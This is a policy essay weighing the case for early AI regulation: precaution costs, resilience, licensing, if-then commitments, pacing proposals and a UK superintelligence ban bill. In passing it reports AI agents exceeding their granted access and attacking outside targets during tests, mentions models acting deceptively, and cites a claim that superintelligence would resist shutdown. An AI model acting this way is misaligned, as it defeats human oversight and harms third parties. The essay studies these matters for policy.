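Thierer (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation*, argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them beforehand should have to make a compelling case. People learn by trial and error, so a rule that prevents trials also prevents learning. Thierer (2022) notes in *Why Innovation Matters and How to Get More of It* that the benefits a rule prevents are also hard to see. A patient injured by a faulty AI diagnosis can complain or sue, but one who dies while a better system awaits approval will probably never hear of it. Officials therefore face more pressure over approving a faulty system than over delaying a better one.

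Thierer accepts that governments should restrict some things, such as uranium and bazookas. He writes that precaution might make sense when the harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. A pandemic started with a model's help would be tangible, irreversible and catastrophic, but nobody can show that it is highly probable, and it is not immediate until a capable model exists. If a danger has to meet all five conditions, governments must wait in some of the cases where a mistake would be worst. Thierer would decide such cases by weighing costs and benefits, but doing this for catastrophes requires probabilities forecasters cannot supply.

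Thierer's position on frontier models is milder than the slogan suggests. In testimony to a congressional subcommittee, he asked Congress to override state rules on these models but also wanted federal bodies to oversee the models' safety and security (Thierer, 2025).

Some opponents of early rules expect market pressure to do much of what those rules would do. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that developers have strong reasons to avoid a catastrophe that would ruin their reputations. Self-driving cars offer some support for this view, since Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, outlasted the more aggressive Cruise. But Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence, which regulators could revoke only because they had already required one.

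### What precaution has cost elsewhere

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, governs how almost every organisation handles personal data, whether or not anyone has come to harm. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares investment in young technology firms in the EU and the United States before and after that date. Relative to the US, weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6%, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%.

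The study covered only the first few months, so some investors may have postponed deals rather than abandoned them. If others moved money from Europe to America, the comparison also overstates Europe's loss, because that money lowers the European figure and also raises the American figure it is compared with.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law caused about a third of the available apps to disappear and halved the number of new ones. Few people would miss most of the apps that disappeared, but halving the number of new apps also removes some future successes, because nobody can tell in advance which ones will succeed. Using a model of the market, they estimated that the law cut the benefit consumers got from apps by about a third in the long run,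 though they did not put a value on the privacy that people gained.

These results apply best to AI rules that bind large numbers of ordinary businesses, such as the EU's duties for high-risk systems. They apply much less to California's SB 53, most of which covers only large frontier developers.

In the R Street Institute's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer's Fight for Technological Freedom*, Thierer's main example is nuclear power, which he says precaution has regulated out of existence. The best measurements of the effects of such precaution come from reactors that governments closed after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Japan shut down all of its reactors and burned more imported fossil fuel, which made electricity more expensive, especially in regions that had relied more on nuclear power. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) compares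 regions and finds that where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. It estimates 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country suffered at the same rate, the total was about 4,600, more than the accident itself killed.

Germany closed more than half of its nuclear capacity after the same accident. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022) used hourly records from power plants to estimate what would have happened without the closures. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, and that the phase-out cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of that cost came from deaths caused by air pollution.

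Both studies show that a precaution can kill more people than the danger it guards against. The cases they examine resemble withdrawing AI systems that hospitals already rely on, where someone could count the patients who lose out. They are less like a rule that delays an untested model, because nobody knows yet how much good the model would do.

The closures also weaken the case for waiting for evidence, since Japan and Germany acted after a disaster. Governments may overreact to a serious AI accident in the same way. A modest early rule that prevented the accident would then protect the industry as well as the public.

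### Dangers nobody has listed

Companies usually manage risk by listing what could go wrong, estimating how likely and how serious each outcome is, and adding controls until the remaining risk is acceptable. This works for a bridge or a conventional program whose designers know what it is supposed to do. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) argues that it cannot work for generative AI, because the models produce endlessly varied output and people use them inside economies and institutions that nobody fully understands. A rule based on a list of risks cannot prevent unforeseen harms.

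Howell makes the same objection to the EU's AI Act. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) compares the Act to the approval of new medicines, but the comparison fails because nobody can test every use of a general-purpose model. Howell (2024) points out in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors* that developers are still discovering what their own systems can do, and that regulators are in a worse position.

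Lists of high-risk uses can also go out of date or group the wrong things together. The EU's AI Act treats hiring as a high-risk area, for example, but hiring software may reject applicants or merely turn scanned CVs into text. The Act exempts some narrow tasks like text conversion, which helps, but its drafters could make exceptions only for tasks they had thought of.

Howell accepts that society will suffer some harm while it learns about AI. She recommends rules for particular uses and ways to compensate people who are harmed, including insurance. Insurers that charge careless companies more give them a reason to take more care, without legislators having to predict AI's risks.

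So far, insurers have mostly responded by declining to cover AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from corporate policies. Insurers use nine criteria to judge whether they can cover a new kind of risk, and generative AI fails three outright. They do not know how large the biggest loss could be or how often losses will occur, and they cannot see how their customers use AI. A few specialist insurers cover AI, but they pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single lawsuit.

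Insurance also depends on most customers not making claims at the same time. If thousands of companies use the same model and it fails, they may all claim at once. CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents, licensed outside inspectors and government cover for the largest losses. Howell's alternative would need some early rules too, because insurers can't set a price without the information those rules would produce.

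Her argument is strongest against laws that claim to cover every risk, and weaker against a rule about a danger already identified and testable, such as help with a biological weapon. Compensation would also be a poor substitute for testing, since no insurer could pay for a pandemic.

### Large companies

Compliance has fixed costs. A rule that requires $2 million of legal and technical work takes 20% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 million a year and 0.02% of the revenue of one that earns $10 billion. Large companies may therefore welcome rules that hurt them less than their smaller competitors. Howell (2024), in *AI Regulation Increases Certainty*, suggests that a cynic could read AI companies' requests for regulation this way, although she also thinks they may simply want more predictable conditions. Economists use the term regulatory capture for cases where an industry comes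 to steer the agency that is supposed to control it.

GDPR provides some evidence that regulation can increase market concentration. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for purposes such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the law took effect, websites' use of them for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, mainly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Most of the effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

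A legislature can reduce this problem by exempting small companies, as California and New York have done, although it may then miss a dangerous model made by one of them. A licence required before training or release would be harder to fix this way, because even a lenient licensing office takes time to answer.

Large companies can also benefit when governments wait. The Washington Examiner article *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* argues that late regulation of social media allowed the leading companies to entrench their power. By the time legislators act, the companies that grew fastest while unregulated have the most money to spend on influencing the rules.

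### Power over who may build AI

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor direct their strongest criticism at what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences and bans on publishing model weights. They argue that knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread and training gets cheaper every year, so governments would need ever stricter surveillance to keep control. In their view, these policies would also make more of society depend on a few models. A flaw in a dominant model could then affect everyone who uses it, just as worms spread quickly in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Fewer outside researchers would be able to study the models, too.

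Their second, political objection is that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, such as the belief that AI may cause a catastrophe. This has some force against a ban on research. But people who live near a dangerous activity can also reasonably refuse to bear its risks, and they had no say in a company's decision to proceed. The principle doesn't show whose objection should count for more.

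A year later, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argued that an intervention is more extraordinary, and so harder to justify, if it rests on anticipated harm, restricts people other than those who would cause the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic that June arguably had all three features.

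Kapoor and Narayanan also cite encryption as a historical warning. The US government once restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, because officials feared that criminals would use it. Courts and later administrations removed most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan expect similar demands for control over AI to keep growing, because published models are at most months behind the frontier. A government that wanted to keep a capability out of circulation would have to restrict one model after another.

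A delay of a few months can still be valuable because software companies can use it to fix flaws before attackers learn to find them. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could help defenders in this way. Their argument is therefore a strong one against a permanent attempt to keep AI in a few hands, but a much weaker one against a short, public and limited delay.

### Countries with fewer rules

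Thierer told Congress that a patchwork of state laws would be like "shooting ourselves in the foot" at the start of a race with China. He blames Europe's weak technology industry on its habit of regulating first. Developers can also move to countries with friendlier rules, a practice he calls global innovation arbitrage. A country that loses its industry this way is no safer, because the same models still reach it from abroad.

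The GDPR studies suggest that regulation explains part of Europe's weakness, but they cannot show how much. European companies also have less venture capital to draw on and must sell in many languages. China complicates the argument, since its rules for AI companies are strict and DeepSeek still produced a leading model. A developer also cannot escape the EU's AI Act by moving, because the Act applies to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU. To avoid the Act, it would have to give up a market of some 450 million potential customers.

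Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that countries will compete by using AI carelessly. If a hospital adopts an unsafe system, most of the victims are in the same country, so its government has good reason to prevent the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compare nuclear weapons, which produced an arms race, with nuclear power, which did not. They leave out military AI, and their argument is weaker for harms that cross borders. A country that lets a developer release a dangerous model may gain the revenue while other countries suffer many of the attacks the model makes possible.

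The competitive argument is strongest against rules that stop a careful developer from improving its models, and it gives little reason to oppose incident reports or better defences. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats resilience and risk management as central to a competitive strategy. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that the United States can't stop frontier AI from spreading through export controls. If this is right, every country will have to live with powerful foreign models, whatever rules it sets for its own models.

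### AI as normal technology

All of these arguments are stronger if society has time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it will, because they think AI will transform the economy over decades. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to resemble electricity or the internet, which also changed the world.

"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both of these from adoption. Methods can improve very quickly, but products take longer when mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because companies could not let them learn by crashing millions of times. Adoption is slower still because organisations have to change how they work, as factory owners did when they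 redesigned their buildings around electric power.

Evidence from 2026 mostly supports Kapoor and Narayanan on the economy. In May, they could point to ordinary economic growth, US unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and pay even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. Spending on AI has grown faster than most forecasters expected, but the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in July was still less than a thousandth of world output. The insurers' retreat is also the kind of institutional obstacle the theory predicts.

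AI companies have adopted AI far more quickly. METR's assessment that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic suggests that the slowest organisations are a poor guide to the fastest. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to change, so slow diffusion gives almost no reassurance about cyberattacks or biological weapons.

In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, when they launched a research organisation. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, and still want resilience at the centre of policy. Their tone has changed more than their conclusions. The 2025 essay described the automation of AI research by AI as possible, but a gradual increase as more likely than a sudden break. The researchers now plan regular tests for early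 signs of such automation. In the first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by AI agents. Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who defend existing institutions for their own sake, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

### Resilience as an alternative

Resilience is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer it to controls on models because a model often lacks information about how its output will be used. A persuasive email may be part of a sales campaign or an attempt to steal passwords. Blocking all such emails would make a model useless to honest companies, while spam filters, safer browsers and staff training protect people against fraudulent emails, whoever sends them. Similarly, companies that make DNA to order can check orders for dangerous sequences,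 whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot or a textbook.

Powerful tools can help defenders too. For years, anyone has been able to download free programs that search software for flaws far faster than a person can. Attackers can use these programs, but the software's owners know it better and can fix the flaws they find.

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups. They call the first three "no regret" because they expect those policies to help however AI develops.

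| Group | Examples | Does it help if AI becomes very hard to control? |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting society's foundations | A free press, fair labour markets | Yes |
| Building the capacity to respond | Technical experts in government, research on risks, transparency from developers | Yes |
| Defences and warnings | Incident reporting, whistleblower protection, early warning systems | Yes |
| Spreading AI and its oversight widely | Openly published models, more competition, several regulators instead of one | It may make control harder |

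Several of the no-regret policies would require a legislature to pass laws before anyone has shown serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore oppose early limits on building AI, but not early regulation in general, and many people who fear a catastrophe agree with them on reporting and transparency. They recommend using the fourth group cautiously and being ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. Changing course would be hard with published models, since nobody can recall them.

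Resilience also costs money and needs cooperation among agencies, hospitals, schools and power companies. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government's record on resilience has been disappointing. A legislature that rejects restrictions because it expects resilience to work better should check whether anyone is funding it.

### Harms too fast or too large

Suppose someone releases a virus and infections double every three days. If nothing slows the spread, one case becomes about a million in 60 days and a billion in 90. A vaccine that takes 100 days to develop would come too late for most people, so a plan to respond after the release would fail however competent the officials were. If clean indoor air and early detection had already stretched the doubling time to six days, there would be only about 33,000 cases after 90 days. Preparation can therefore work extremely well, but only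 if it is in place before the attack and suits the virus.

Recovery depends on the size of the harm as well as its speed. A country can recover from an attack on one hospital by sending patients to others and borrowing staff. If the same flaw shuts down every hospital and the power grid, no other hospital can take the patients or lend staff. Recovery from human extinction is impossible by definition, so resilience can help only by preventing it.

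Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic loss of control the most speculative of the dangers they discuss. They argue that organisations give a system access to important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, and that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail early. This is a sensible account of how a bank adopts software, but it fits the 2026 incidents badly because the agents that broke into outside systems during testing used access that nobody had given them. Those agents did little damage, and ordinary security would have stopped some of them. But if future systems become much better at getting past defences, those defences will be weakest when society most needs them.

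For dangers of this kind, restricting the model may be the only measure that takes effect early enough. Even a temporary restriction can be useful. If published models will match a dangerous capability in six months, withholding the first model that has it gives vaccine makers, software companies and hospitals six months to prepare, though the benefit depends on how they use the time.

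## What uncertainty can justify, from monitoring to bans

Withholding a model for six months burdens its developer and users much more than asking for a test report, so a government needs a stronger reason to require the delay. Legislators may know enough to justify asking for the report even if they know very little about future AI.

### How much risk each measure needs

The table applies the break-even test to six measures in the United States over ten years. It shows how much each measure would have to lower the chance of a harm to be worth its cost. The costs of the measures are illustrative. At $10 million a life, a pandemic that killed a million Americans would be a loss of $10 trillion, and extinction would be a loss of $3,400 trillion.

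| Measure | Cost | What a government cannot undo | Drop needed in the chance of the pandemic | Drop needed in the chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State expertise and emergency plans | $1 billion | Money already spent | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3.4 million |
| Disclosure | $2 billion | Secrets that have become public | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| Outside testing | $10 billion | Secrets that leak, short delays | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 340,000 |
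| Licensing | $100 billion | Products that companies gave up on | 1 in 100 | 1 in 34,000 |
| A delay of some months | $300 billion | Benefits that people missed | 3 in 100 | 1 in 11,000 |
| A ten-year prohibition | $2.9 trillion | A decade of missed benefits | 29 in 100 | 1 in 1,200 |

The risk has to be larger than these drops, because no measure removes all of it. If outside tests prevented a tenth of such pandemics, they would break even when the chance of one was 1 in 100 over the decade. A prohibition that prevented half of them would break even at a 58% chance, and hardly any forecaster would put it that high. If the same prohibition halved the risk of extinction, it would break even when that risk was about 0.17%, or higher if it also delayed medicines.

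Fear of a pandemic on this scale can therefore justify testing and perhaps licensing, but not a ten-year ban on advanced AI. People who want such a ban have to base their case on the risk of extinction or something close to it, and forecasters have the least evidence about those outcomes.

### Preparation that cannot wait

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that people should start preparing now, because AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. At that rate, a legislature that spent two years on a bill would face more than twenty years' worth of change in the meantime. They also argue that some problems can't be left for more capable AI systems to solve later.

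This argument holds even if an intelligence explosion is unlikely, because a government that prepares for one that never happens loses only some money. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people should expect to change their minds, perhaps about basic things. That favours hiring staff and rehearsing plans over writing detailed rules, since a government can redirect a team of engineers faster than it can amend a statute.

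In September, Britain's AI minister announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build a government team for incidents involving AI agents (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). That is less than £2 per resident. The second programme would be useful even if models stopped improving, because agents had already got into outside systems that summer.

A law can also require the government to rehearse its response to a dangerous AI system. The campaign group ControlAI has drafted a bill for Britain, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, whose main purpose is a ban. The draft would also give ministers six months to write response plans covering the police, the armed forces and essential services, and would make them test those plans in an exercise every six months. Parliament could adopt these requirements without the rest of the bill.

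State expertise also carries some risk. According to Narayan, one of the summer's incidents happened at the UK's AI Security Institute, where an agent with internet access went beyond what its operators intended during a test. The institute stopped the work, investigated and published its findings. A government that tests dangerous models needs security at least as good as what it expects from developers.

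### Reports, outside tests and licences

To justify compulsory disclosure, a legislature needs a plausible account of how a harm could happen and some reason to think the reports would reveal it. A legislature can repeal a reporting duty, but it can't undo the publication of a test result that helps attackers, so officials should receive the most sensitive results privately.

Outside testing needs somewhat better evidence, such as worrying results from similar models, because it exposes a company's secrets to more people and can delay a release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a form that avoids some of the delay. Evaluators would work inside each frontier company with roughly the access of an employee, as some bank supervisors do. They could then examine how a company trains a model as well as the finished product. Anthropic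 has committed to this and has begun working with such evaluators.

A company can still limit what voluntary evaluators tell the public. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript of a parliamentary hearing on 30 November, the MP Liam Byrne complains that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence. Byrne chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which lists the lack of a legal power to access models among the gaps in British law. Burnham, the prime minister, told him that independent experts should check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies.

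A licence goes further, because the company may not train or release a model until an official agrees. Suppose 1 in 50 new models is dangerous, and the licensing office's tests catch 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly hold up 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 applications, the office would stop 18 of the 20 dangerous models and hold up 98 safe ones, or more than five safe models for each dangerous one. If a dangerous model could start a pandemic, those delays would be well worth accepting. If only 1 model in 1,000 were dangerous, the office would hold up 111 safe models for each dangerous one it stopped, and the delays would be much harder to justify.

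Legislators who want a licence therefore need a rough idea of how common dangerous models are and how good the tests are. Amodei wants the government to be able to block both releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk, under a clear procedure that prevents arbitrary decisions. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, quotes this proposal in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). He supports the power but doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so weak. That seems right, and it is a reason to let companies appeal and to make officials explain their decisions publicly.

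Companies might also use a licence as a defence in court. Amodei opposes this and wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they comply with AI law. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz strongly agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but adds that liability is not enough on its own.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment puts off the expensive part of a precaution until someone finds the capability that makes it necessary. As Karnofsky (2024) describes the form, if a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and will delay deployment if necessary. A commitment about biological weapons might have four parts:

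- **Capability:** the model can guide someone with no scientific training through making a weapon.
- **Test:** the developer removes the model's safeguards and measures how much it helps novices with harmless tasks of similar difficulty.
- **Safeguard:** the developer blocks dangerous answers, watches for people trying to get around the block, and protects the weights from theft.
- **If the safeguard is missing:** the developer does not release the model, and stops training a more capable one if it cannot protect the weights.

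The last part matters most. Without it, a developer could find the capability, report that the safeguard wasn't ready and release the model anyway.

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) points out that people can agree on such a commitment without agreeing on whether major AI risks are imminent. If the capability never arrives, the developer pays for some tests but never has to delay anything. This makes if-then commitments a good choice when people disagree about timing, provided that a test can detect the capability before it does harm.

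Developers may also reinterpret the condition when meeting it becomes expensive. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an online essay, considers promises people might have made in 2020 to pause AI development if a model behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. The essay argues that models have since done such things, or nearly done them, and that companies should therefore pause. Nobody made those promises, and many people would reply that the behaviour was milder than they had feared. But a developer could say the same about a real commitment, so it helps to specify the exact test in advance and let an outsider judge the result.

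In its 2025 approach to the safety of artificial general intelligence, Google DeepMind deferred work on some risks until evidence of them appeared. It assumed that capabilities would not jump suddenly as long as computing power and research effort grew gradually. Even if that is true, research effort can grow very quickly once AI does much of the research, and people might then have only weeks of warning. Deferring work on a risk makes sense if people can build the safeguard in the time they are likely to have after evidence appears. That may be true of a filter for dangerous answers, but it probably isn't true of a reliable method for controlling systems more capable than people.

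In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its unilateral commitments to pause. There is a reasonable case for this, because a company that pauses alone bears the whole burden while its competitors may release the same capability anyway. But a promise gives the public little protection if the company can withdraw it when it becomes hard to keep. Amodei (2026) still writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it was possible to build AI safely, but that assurance includes no test that an outsider could apply. A statute that imposed the same condition on every developer would answer the objection about competitors, at least within one country.

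### When a law takes two years

A law also needs a warning that lasts longer than the legislature takes to act. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a 24-month delay covers 24/3.6, or about 6.7, doublings:

2^6.7 ≈ 100

By the time the law took effect, models would then be able to complete tasks about a hundred times as long as they could when a member introduced it. The growth depends heavily on the doubling time, as the table shows. Narayan cites the five-month figure from the AI Security Institute, which measured the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete. The institute also found that the newest models were well above that trend.

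| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Growth in 24 months | Growth in 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | METR's tasks, November 2026 | About 100 times | 3.2 times |
| 5 months | AI Security Institute's cyber tasks since late 2024 | 28 times | 2.3 times |
| 7 months | METR's older trend | 11 times | 1.8 times |

Suppose a model would need a time horizon of 1,000 hours to do something dangerous. Starting from 27 hours, models would get there in about 19 months at the fastest rate and 36 months at the slowest. If a legislature began work today on a law that takes two years, the law would arrive five months too late at the fastest rate and a year early at the slowest. Legislators can't know which rate will hold, and a longer time horizon doesn't translate directly into danger. But if they don't start until models reach 500 hours, they will be too late at any of these rates.

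*Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's tree-creature, who needs a whole day to say hello. In it, Amodei notes that models could hardly write one sensible line of code four years earlier and now write most of the software at the big AI companies. Parliaments can at least ask questions faster than they can legislate. In October, Lord Nagaraju asked whether the House of Lords should try out a regular slot for questions on AI. The answer, nine days later, was that existing procedures were flexible enough and that the responsible committee had no plans for one (Nagaraju and Ponsonby, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

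### Expiry dates, reviews and delegated powers

A legislature can shorten the delay by passing a broad law early and delegating the details to ministers or a regulator. ControlAI's draft names four skills that would suggest a system was becoming dangerous, including breaking into computers and manipulating people. A minister could add others by regulation if both Houses of Parliament approved. Parliament could then respond to a new danger by voting on a page or two of text instead of passing a new act.

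The drawback is weaker scrutiny, which matters more as the penalties get heavier. Under the draft, a minister would also prescribe the precautions that developers must take during training, and breaking those rules would be a crime. The minister would have to explain the evidence to Parliament, but the rules would take effect unless either House objected. This level of scrutiny is defensible for a duty to report, but much less so for a power to shut down a company's research.

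An expiry date makes early action easier to justify because it limits how long a mistake can last. The draft would let a minister order a developer to stop a dangerous activity even if the developer had broken no law, but for no more than six months at a time. To renew the order, the minister would have to review it and give Parliament reasons. But the draft sets no expiry date for the ban itself, which would restrict far more people than any single order.

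Expiry dates can also remove a good rule at a bad time, for example when a divided legislature fails to renew it. A review clause avoids this by leaving the rule in force while officials reconsider it. But a duty to review doesn't guarantee a change, as the EU's outdated compute threshold shows. It seems sensible to let restrictions on research expire unless the legislature renews them, and to keep reporting duties in force until it repeals them, because a mistaken restriction does much more harm than an unnecessary report.

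The interval between reviews also matters. At the fastest doubling rate, the length of tasks that models can complete grows tenfold in a year but only about threefold in six months. ControlAI's draft requires the minister to review the evidence behind its training precautions at least every six months. An annual review would suit the EU's list of high-risk uses, but would probably be too slow for a rule about what frontier models can do.

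### Slowing the frontier

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. The best argument for their request is that countries can't slow down together in an emergency unless they have already worked out how to check on one another. The strongest objection is that the same tools could give governments lasting control over who may do AI research. A legislature can fund the tools without deciding to use them, so justifying the request takes much less evidence than justifying a pause.

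Amodei called for a slowdown in September. He wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling capable ones. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is the argument from option value, and it depends on people using the time to learn.

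Amodei gave two reasons for urgency: AI had begun to speed up AI research, and in the Hugging Face incident a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast is based on very few incidents. Narayan writes that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the summer's incidents, which is a stronger argument for better security than for a slowdown. But he notes that the affected organisations had met the security standards where they operated.

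In November Amodei proposed requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build later ones. An agency could extend the wait. Anthropic will itself wait 14 days, as an experiment. The company also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time.

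Forecasters have estimated how much time these measures would buy:

| Measure | Lifland's median estimates | Estimates by Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | None |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI research becomes fully automated 2 weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work 4 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
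| Longer wait for every new model | 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days later, for a wait of 60 days |

The second set comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Both sets rely on the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Gould and Bostock explain that a waiting period delays ASI so little because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The training delay has even less effect because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low, but it would have to be very wrong for the actual delay to be a year.

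That is a strong objection if the training delay is meant to put off dangerous capabilities. Amodei's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment before training began. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If some of those were serious, the delay may have been well worthwhile. Still, one company made the decision by its own standard, and in January it will judge for itself whether it has met that standard.

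Critics find the 14-day wait too short to matter. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where a sensible driver would stop instead of slowing down a little. Häggström supposes that AI reaches a critical level after six more generations of models, in which case the waits would total 84 days. The best defence of the wait is that it lets a company practise, which is why Lifland, who wants much more, thinks it is useful.

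A longer unilateral delay could let competitors catch up. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By Lifland's estimates, a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up perhaps two to five months of that lead, so the United States could probably wait that long and stay ahead. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but that is longer than the whole lead. Judging by his own figures, he seems to need an agreement with China for a delay that long, although he calls for legislation at home first.

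Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. He wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, they would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead. The best argument for a pause is that nobody knows how to align a superintelligent system with high confidence, and Lifland expects that learning how will take many years. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because it would give up great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

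Their disagreement is mostly about how quickly researchers can learn to control AI. If they need one or two years, waiting periods and a limited agreement might provide most of that time. If they need ten, measures that add a few months do little except provide practice. A short pause could also test whether other countries would follow, a use that Amodei's objection does not account for. But a government that paused for this reason would need to decide in advance how long to wait for them.

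### Banning superintelligence

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British parliament to prohibit artificial superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked the prime minister to support it, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government refused and said it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks, as Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law without the government's help.

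ControlAI's draft bill defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage national security because it can overcome or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly worked towards such a system could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and could not use good intentions as a defence.

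Sobel argues in PoliticsHome that nobody would control a superintelligent system built with anything like today's methods, and that it would resist attempts to shut it down. If he is right, a legislature cannot wait for proof, because proof would come only once a system existed that no law could stop. He also told Parliament that AI promises vast benefits for science and medicine. In his view, people could keep most of those benefits and give up only the most dangerous systems. That comes close to meeting the conditions under which maximin is a reasonable rule.

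Many of the same abilities produce both the benefits and the danger. Nobody could prove that a company had built a system able to defeat the army until it was too late, so the draft also covers earlier steps. It would treat work designed to make a model materially better at breaking into computers as helping to develop superintelligence. But security companies want that ability to find flaws before attackers do, so a ban covering such early work would give up some of the benefits Sobel wants to keep.

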